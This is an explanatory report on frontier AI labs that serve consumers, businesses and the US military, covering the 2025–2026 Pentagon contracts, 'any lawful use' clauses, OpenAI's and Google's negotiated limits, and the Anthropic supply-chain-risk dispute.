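# Frontier AI labs that serve consumers, businesses and the military: how the mix of roles affects safety governance

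## What a hybrid lab is and how the three roles came together

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. These models write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The few companies that train them include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to SpaceX. They first offered these models to the public and to software developers. Since 2024 several have also begun supplying armed forces and intelligence agencies. A hybrid lab is a frontier lab that serves consumers, businesses and military or intelligence customers at the same time.

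Many companies have both civilian and military customers. Boeing sells airliners and fighter jets, but it designs and builds them as separate products. A hybrid lab trains a model once, at great expense, and often supplies versions of it to consumers, businesses and the military. Its safety governance therefore has to serve customers with quite different demands. Safety governance here means the rules, people and procedures by which a lab decides whether to supply a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards are technical measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, screening what users type, and monitoring.

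### What the lab owes each customer

Consumers use the app, usually through a free account or a monthly subscription. They accept standard terms they cannot negotiate, so most of their protection comes from general law. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bars companies from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, so a lab may not misdescribe how safe its chatbot is or what it does with people's conversations. State attorneys general enforce similar statutes. The United States has no general federal privacy law, though California and other states let residents see and delete the data a company holds on them. European regulators have stronger powers and can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Injured users can also sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's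 suicide. Courts have not yet settled to what extent a chatbot's words count as a defective product.

Business customers, who range from lone programmers to banks, rely mainly on their contracts for protection. Labs typically promise a level of security and confidentiality, and they usually agree not to train on the customer's data without permission. If a lab breaks these promises, the customer can leave or claim damages, normally up to a cap set in the contract. Often the contract is with a reseller instead of the lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and Anthropic owes those three companies at least $269 billion for computing power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The legal position is less certain when models act for users instead of only answering them. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October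 2026, it warned that nobody yet knows when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation deploying it, or whether contractual caps on liability will hold, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

The military customer is a government department, which sometimes buys through another contractor. In the United States it is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, though only Congress can change the official name, as Vincent (2026) noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Most Pentagon purchases follow a long federal rulebook, under which officials write detailed requirements for the supplier to meet. A prototype agreement, which is a contract for trying out new technology, leaves many more terms open to negotiation. This can matter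 a great deal to a software company because standard defence clauses can give the government "unlimited rights" in software developed with government money, including the right to change it, disclose it and let others use it, as Bowne (2023) explains in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*.

Military work requires secrecy. Staff need security clearances to use classified networks, the government computer systems that hold secret information, and disclosing what is on them can be a crime. A supplier that disappoints the Pentagon can lose its contract and its chance of future ones. The government may also designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude the supplier from its systems on national-security grounds. The Pentagon can go to a regulator or a court, as an unhappy consumer or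 business would, but it also holds state powers over its supplier and decides much of what the supplier may tell anyone else.

### From a ban to eight agreements

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which lists the forbidden uses of its models, banned all "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to apply AI to certain kinds of surveillance or to technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) treats both changes as a retreat from the companies' earlier commitments. The changes also allowed the two labs to sign the contracts that followed, which the old wording would have ruled out.

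Anthropic instead worked through partners. In November 2024 it agreed with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer Claude to the US government through Amazon's cloud. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a government version, meaning a model that a lab trains or configures for official customers. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*, Anthropic designed it to handle classified material, perform better in languages that matter to intelligence work and understand defence documents, and some agencies were already using it when it was announced. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Gov earlier that year.

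On 16 June 2025 OpenAI (2025) brought its public-sector work into a programme called OpenAI for Government. The programme's first contract was a pilot with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's examples of uses were uncontroversial: health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and cyber defence. It also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policy.

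Four weeks later, on 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* calls them prototype agreements with a two-year window and describes the other three companies as joining OpenAI, so OpenAI's award appears to be the June contract counted again. The labs were to build "agentic" tools, which carry out a sequence of steps instead of answering one question. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. xAI launched a product line called Grok for Government at the same time.

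More detail came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained over 400 heavily redacted pages. (The outlet is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.) The stated aim of the prototypes was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Besides supplying software, the labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, train its staff, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies assess the dangers of their own products is a conflict of interest. Her objection has some force, because under these terms each lab both sells a model and advises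 the buyer on how dangerous such models are. But the labs probably know more than anyone about what their next models will do, and the contracts give this as the reason for asking them.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal intended to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini. The next step was to move from prototypes to classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this step in February 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the lab's usage policy prohibits it. OpenAI, Google and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon, but Anthropic did not.

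On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies. Breaking Defense (2026) reported seven companies in the morning and an eighth, Oracle, later that day. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the final list as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use". Eleven months earlier OpenAI had described its own policy as the limit on what the Pentagon could do, but the public description of the new agreements mentions only the law. The Pentagon has not published the contracts, so it is hard to tell whether they contain narrower terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the full text in a July 2026 letter and asked why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, a start-up that had yet to release a model to the public (Warren, 2026).

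The eight companies are not eight hybrid labs. Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mostly rent out computing power.

### How little the military pays, and why labs want the work anyway

Each of the July 2025 agreements could bring in at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year if the Pentagon spent the full amount. Anthropic, by comparison, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and $16.956 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $200 million in roughly 26 hours. Sacra estimates that by the end of October the company was earning at a rate of $80 billion a year, and $100 million is about an eighth of one per cent of that. The ceiling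 is also small beside the annual revenue of OpenAI, which runs to tens of billions of dollars, and of Google and Microsoft, which runs to hundreds of billions.

The contract was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Franzen puts revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16 billion, and at that pace $100 million a year would have been around 4 per cent of the total. Civilian sales then grew about fourteenfold in twelve months. The contract's ceiling is also an imperfect measure of military income, because it leaves out sales through Palantir and the cloud companies, work for other agencies, and the classified-network agreements of 2026, whose value nobody has published. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, it would be a little over 1 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue.

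User numbers are just as lopsided, with consumers far outnumbering military users. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites an Emarketer forecast that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. ChatGPT's share is more than 100 million people. GenAI.mil had drawn 1.3 million users in its first five months, by the War Department's count. Some people belong to both groups. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home.

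So direct income does not explain much of the labs' interest. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, Bowne asked AI companies why they sell to the Pentagon. Bowne identified 370 US-based firms whose AI products could have a defence use and invited all of them to fill in a 73-question survey. It was completed by 111 firms, mostly through senior executives. Bowne then interviewed 15 of the respondents, chosen for variety in size, funding and experience of defence work.

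About three-quarters of the firms had a positive or very positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, and about the same share agreed that competing for its contracts is slower and harder than competing for commercial ones. In the interviews, every executive mentioned revenue and profit, but they also agreed strongly that a defence contract helps to win other customers. One, from a large company selling to businesses, called the Pentagon's approval "a credential towards security and trust" and for that reason valued a defence contract above a retail contract of the same size. A start-up's chief executive accepted a thin margin on defence work because he or she expected to earn ten times as much from commercial buyers impressed by it. Others mentioned patriotism, interesting problems and the pleasure of dealing with people who care about a mission. If frontier labs reason in the same way,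 the military role is worth more to them than its direct revenue, because it also helps them win business customers.

Bowne also asked what limits firms would set on military work. About 76 per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. When asked about the Pentagon using their own product for lethal purposes, 65 per cent were comfortable, 11 per cent were uncomfortable and the rest were neutral. No interviewee described military use as a deal-breaker. Several distinguished between general tools that a soldier might also use and products made only for combat, and one compared this to building cars for the Pentagon but not tanks. Several start-ups would not supply anything for lethal use even with a human in control, though most of the firms would. The firmest refusals concerned intellectual property, with several executives saying they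 would refuse any contract that gave the government unlimited rights in their software. Some of the unease about weapons was also commercial, as executives worried that civilian customers would leave a company known for lethal AI.

These results need careful interpretation because the respondents were volunteers, about 84 per cent of them from small businesses, and they knew that the Pentagon employed Bowne. The thesis also dates from February 2023, before any of the contracts described above, and does not single out frontier labs. Bowne concluded that ethical concerns would probably not do much to limit the Pentagon's access to commercial AI. That has been true for the labs that signed in 2026, but not for Anthropic, whose model the Pentagon was then relying on for classified work.

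### Which labs play which roles

The table sets out the position in late 2026 for six American companies and one French one.

| Lab | Consumers | Businesses | Military and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Enterprise; models for developers | 2025 prototype agreement; 2026 classified-network agreement; ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil |
| Google | Gemini | Google Cloud, which also resells Claude | 2025 prototype agreement; 2026 classified-network agreement; first model on GenAI.mil |
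| Anthropic | Claude, with a small share of the public | Its main source of growth | Claude Gov; 2025 prototype agreement; no 2026 agreement, and now under a supply-chain risk designation |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok | Models for developers | Grok for Government; 2025 prototype agreement; 2026 classified-network agreement; Grok on GenAI.mil |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Office software and cloud, including other labs' models | 2026 classified-network agreement; no 2025 prototype agreement |
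| Meta | Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook | Llama models that companies can download and run | Has let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama since November 2024; not among the eight of May 2026 |
| Mistral (France) | A chat assistant | Models for companies, which can run them on their own machines | Framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry; partnership with Helsing, a German defence company |

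OpenAI, Google and SpaceX clearly fit the definition of a hybrid lab. Microsoft does too, although it relies partly on models that other labs train. Anthropic is harder to classify because it built all three roles but has since lost most of its military one. A Pentagon official told Vincent in September 2026 that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had already moved to other companies' models, and later that month a federal appeals court upheld the designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Anyone who has downloaded one of Meta's Llama models can run it without further contact with the company, so Meta can set licence terms but has no practical way to monitor a military user or cut one off. Mistral combines the same roles outside the United States, though it has obligations to a different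 government under different law.

### Where the duties collide

A hybrid lab's duties conflict in four decisions. The first, release, is whether a new model is ready for use and with which safeguards. A refusal that protects a teenager on a free account may obstruct an intelligence analyst with a legitimate task. The second, access, is who gets the model and for what purposes. If a lab gives the Pentagon or a few large companies a powerful model early, everyone else has to wait, perhaps exposed to whatever the model can do. But turning the Pentagon away may hurt the lab's other business.

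Disclosure becomes an issue after something goes wrong. If a model fails on a classified network, the version that banks and schoolchildren use may have the same flaw, but the lab may not be free to tell them. Oversight, the last of the four, concerns who may check the lab's work. Outside researchers can test a public chatbot by opening an account, but they need the government's permission to test a model on a classified network, and even the lab's own safety staff may need clearances.

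## Who decides what the military may use a model for

A lab first limits use through its usage policy, which covers all customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, whether through a free account, a company's software or a cloud reseller. It forbids using Claude for designing or operating weapons, for "battlefield management", or for tracking people without their consent, even by analysing data someone else has already collected. Under these rules, an army could use Claude for little beyond office work.

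For that reason Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with a government customer if it judges that those restrictions still control the possible harm. In 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns. It kept its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship and disinformation for those agencies, according to its support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. By January 2026 the Pentagon had much looser terms, which also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as they had from the start.

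The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to the policy, so only contracts backed its limits. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and had no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model. Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. If it learned of a breach, it could protest, end the arrangement or withhold the next model. The Intercept reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran.

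### The order to accept "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, extended the demand to every supplier. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July) (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that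 do not reliably do what people intend.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law sets the limits on military use, rather than a document the lab writes. The Pentagon's own lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful, and a court may never hear of a use on a classified network. Some of the limits on the Pentagon also come from its own policies, which it can change without Congress. Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, points out that its rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy and not a statute (Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*). The directive also does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, explained to Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that it only sets up a process in which senior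 leaders review such weapons and may approve them.

Anthropic refused the clause on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described the weapons at issue as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in selecting and engaging targets. This limit is narrow. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including for "target identification", which neither of the two limits rules out as long as people make the decision to strike. The two sides may also have been close to agreement. On 4 March, after Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

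### What OpenAI's agreement adds to the law

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, claimed stronger protections than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI also published part of the contract, which allowed use "for all lawful purposes" and then set a series of limits. The company announced further limits on 2 March.

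The table compares each published limit with what the Pentagon already had to do under existing law and its own policy.

| Limit | Did law or policy already require it? | What OpenAI's agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Yes, by definition | No new limit on use |
| Autonomous systems must go through the testing in Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | Yes | Possibly holds the Pentagon to the 2023 version |
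| The model will not take other high-stakes decisions where the same authorities require human approval | Yes, by definition | No new limit on use |
| Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives | Yes | No new limit on use |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Largely | Little, since monitoring under some constraint may continue |
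| No domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | Yes | No new limit on use |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data (added 2 March) | Only in part, because agencies may buy such data | A new limit on deliberate surveillance |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) (announced 2 March) | No | Shuts out whole agencies until OpenAI agrees otherwise |
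| Cloud deployment only, with OpenAI's own safeguards and security-cleared staff | No | Gives OpenAI some means of noticing a breach |

Most of the original limits on use therefore restate rules that already bound the Pentagon. They still have some value to OpenAI, because if the Pentagon broke one of those rules it would also break the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. But those limits don't help OpenAI if it objects to a lawful use.

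OpenAI says the Pentagon would have to keep to current standards even if someone later relaxed the relevant laws and policies, because the contract refers to them as they stand today. The published text clearly supports this only for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. The year in "National Security Act of 1947" is part of the name of a law that Congress has amended many times, and the human-control clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished part of the contract could set the date for all the laws and policies.

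OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device itself. The restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its signal over a battlefield, but less of one for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could receive orders from a model in a distant data centre.

The March amendment came after critics noticed a gap in the surveillance terms. The original wording covered only "private information", and according to SiliconANGLE (2026) it did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers. The new wording bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with bought data. It is the clearest case of OpenAI winning a limit on use that the law does not impose. However, the ban opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could read it as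 prohibiting only surveillance that is already illegal, though that reading would leave little reason to mention bought data.

The exclusion of the NSA is less secure than it looks, because it appears only in OpenAI's account of what the Pentagon "affirmed", not in the contract language that OpenAI published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that serving agencies such as the NSA would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). OpenAI could therefore agree to the change without announcing it.

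### Google, xAI and the released papers

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, but Google appears to have accepted weaker terms in April 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed that Google's agreement contains the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The other details come from The Information, a technology news site. The two sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings.

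Contract lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty, so "should not" is weak wording. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the terms would let the Pentagon carry out mass surveillance of Americans as long as suitable people supervised it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

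xAI has published nothing comparable. Fortune (2026) reported in May that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's, and that Anthropic alone among the AI labs had refused. No public evidence shows whether xAI asked for any limit beyond the law.

The more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 fill in some of this, though less than their length suggests. They are the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Much of the readable text concerns cooperation between the labs and the Pentagon. Google, for instance, was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI". All four labs agreed to refine their models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow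 at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such work casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The term "autonomous systems" is too broad to show that the work contradicts those limits, since it could cover a supply truck or a program that sorts reports.

The government redacted most of the information that would show who decides what the military may use a model for. As the contracts grew, the Pentagon added new deliverables, but officials withheld the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's document of 27 February lets the company send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might show how OpenAI can check whether its red lines are being respected, but the government redacted the section's entire text. The Intercept found no such section in the papers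 on Google and xAI, but those labs may still have oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements.

Even the readable pages may not be from the final version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer at first confirmed as final a passage requesting models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon have since said it came from a draft.

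### One request under each set of terms

Suppose an office in the Pentagon buys a year of phone-location records from a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal information. An analyst asks a model to find every phone that has been near certain military bases more than twice, then work out where each owner lives and who they regularly meet. Most of the owners will be Americans with ordinary reasons for being near the bases.

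The purchase itself is probably legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026) in March that agencies may buy such data and that no current law stops them from analysing it with AI, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance. Toh thinks such large-scale analysis conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, but he accepts that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has addressed it directly. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that officials could use against Americans.

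Anthropic's general policy forbids the request, because the analyst would be tracking people without their consent through data collected earlier. Its exception for intelligence agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis but banned domestic surveillance, so an analyst looking for foreign spies among the phone owners could argue that the exception applies. The two limits that Anthropic defended in 2026 almost certainly rule out the request, since Amodei's own example of mass surveillance was using AI to assemble bought records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". An analyst who looked up a single American in the same records might reply that one search is not mass surveillance, and Anthropic would not see the request in either case.

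A plain "any lawful use" clause allows the analyst to go ahead unless a court or the department's lawyers decide that it is illegal. OpenAI's terms of 27 February probably lead to the same result, because the purchased records may not count as "private information" and monitoring that follows any internal rule is arguably not "unconstrained".

OpenAI's March amendment changes the answer if the analyst sets out to track Americans. It may not if the analyst is looking for foreign agents and the data also includes Americans' records. This is common because brokers do not separate Americans' data from other people's, as Toh told Hendrix. By OpenAI's account of the deal, the NSA could not make the request itself. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and Toh says it is unclear how much the agency shares with the rest of the department. Another office might run the analysis on the NSA's data or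 pass the results to the NSA.

Under Google's reported terms, the analyst could cite a supervisor's review of the output as "appropriate human oversight". Nothing public suggests that xAI's terms would prevent the request.

### Should vendors or officials set the limits?

Michael argues, against Anthropic, that the military's rules should not be in the hands of one private company. Toh and Mullins (2026) quote this view in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* before criticising the Pentagon's dependence on such companies. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it may not become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations".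 O'Neill (2026) argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company that promotes itself as essential to the nation's future cannot then decide when the nation may use its technology to defend itself. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs a lab.

The Pentagon's best evidence concerns emergencies. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic may have meant the call as a way to relax a ban, while a commander would see it as having to reach the company before acting. An appeals court gave weight to the military's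 needs in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the war. It noted that Anthropic had "conclusively barred uses that the Department recently deemed essential", in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

"Veto" is nevertheless a strong word for what Anthropic had. It could not stop an operation or switch off a model, and the Pentagon had accepted the limits when it signed the July 2025 agreement. A seller that refuses certain uses leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The district judge, who ruled for Anthropic in August, took it as undisputed that the Pentagon could choose its supplier. (A federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to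 Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.)

Replacing Claude has proved harder than Hegseth suggested. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. This difficulty supports the Pentagon's fear of depending on a single vendor. It is weaker support for the "any lawful use" clause, because a department that relies on a few labs will still depend on their decisions about what to build and how to train it. The appeal to accountability also assumes that voters and Congress can find out what officials are doing, which is difficult while the contracts stay secret.

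Anthropic defends its limit on weapons mainly by appealing to its knowledge of the product. Amodei says today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. In a January email to the Pentagon, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. A manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and Hegseth's order to tolerate imperfect alignment gives Anthropic a reason to want to limit this use rather than only warn about it.

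But the Pentagon can judge for itself whether a model is reliable. The court found that the department and cloud companies test every new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations. The Pentagon also knows far more than Anthropic about the conditions in which a weapon would operate. And poor reliability justifies only a temporary limit. Amodei says fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, and he offered to help make them more reliable. If Anthropic alone decided when they were reliable enough, it would be making a judgement that most people would expect a government to make, on the basis of tests the public cannot see.

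The argument from reliability is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance easier. Amodei's main objection is that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He argues that it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. When Congress wrote the current rules, sorting through millions of scattered records took more people than any agency could spare.

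A critic could reply that a company worried about the law should ask Congress to change it. Otherwise a few executives fill gaps in the law for everyone, and the next executive may fill them differently. Anthropic can answer that nobody elected it to carry out surveillance either, and that declining to sell a service does not stop Congress from passing a law. Legislators have also known about the purchase of Americans' data for years and have not ended it, despite opposition in both parties.

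Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations raises a more practical objection, which applies especially to hybrid labs. She asks what Anthropic would do if most of the country's licence-plate readers ran on its software, or if large data brokers did. A business customer could then carry out the surveillance and sell the results to the government, and the limit in the Pentagon's contract would not apply. Anthropic's general policy does forbid customers to build tools for the kinds of surveillance it bans, but to apply that rule Anthropic would have to work out what a broker's buyers do with the data.

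Rosen thinks both sides are wrong to focus on contracts, which cannot make up for missing law. In her view, the dispute exposed gaps in public governance that are older than the Trump administration. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in private, without congressional oversight, and so quickly that Altman has called the deal "definitely rushed". Rosen also notes that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, and that neither company's limits cover the way armies already use AI to suggest targets, because those systems are not fully autonomous. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who is no ally of the Pentagon, agrees with part of its complaint. She told The Intercept that companies should not decide the guardrails for warfare, because those are obligations of the state.

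Rosen's position fits the contracts best of the three. The result of the worked example differed between labs, and with OpenAI it changed within three days, although Americans' rights had not changed. The position's weakness is that it offers no protection until Congress acts. In the meantime, OpenAI's ban on deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data exists only because the company asked for it under pressure from critics.

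Congress has moved slowly so far. Toh says the last annual defence act requires the Pentagon to tell legislators when it waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons, which he calls "the bare minimum". In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put firm limits into the defence bill for 2027. A more modest bipartisan Senate bill, introduced that month, would have the Secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Congress might learn from the reports about a use such as the phone-location search, but voluntary guidance would not prohibit it.

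## How a government customer can put pressure on a lab's other business

Most of the Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic came from the company's other customers. When Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause on 26 February 2026, its Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. Within a day, officials had moved to cut the company off from every federal agency and every business that sells to the military. Anthropic later estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

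### From an ultimatum to a government-wide ban

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure, according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" and made two threats.

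Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without its two limits. The Act, a 1950 law, lets the president make companies put national-defence orders ahead of other work.

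Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, thought the threats contradicted each other, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The Pentagon has a partial answer, which is that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the buyer depends on it. But that doesn't explain why it would consider forcing a company it distrusted to remain its supplier. Hegseth chose to exclude the company, so neither court had to decide whether the Act can make a lab drop its usage limits or retrain a model.

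At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

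Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within days, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. Most of these agencies had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

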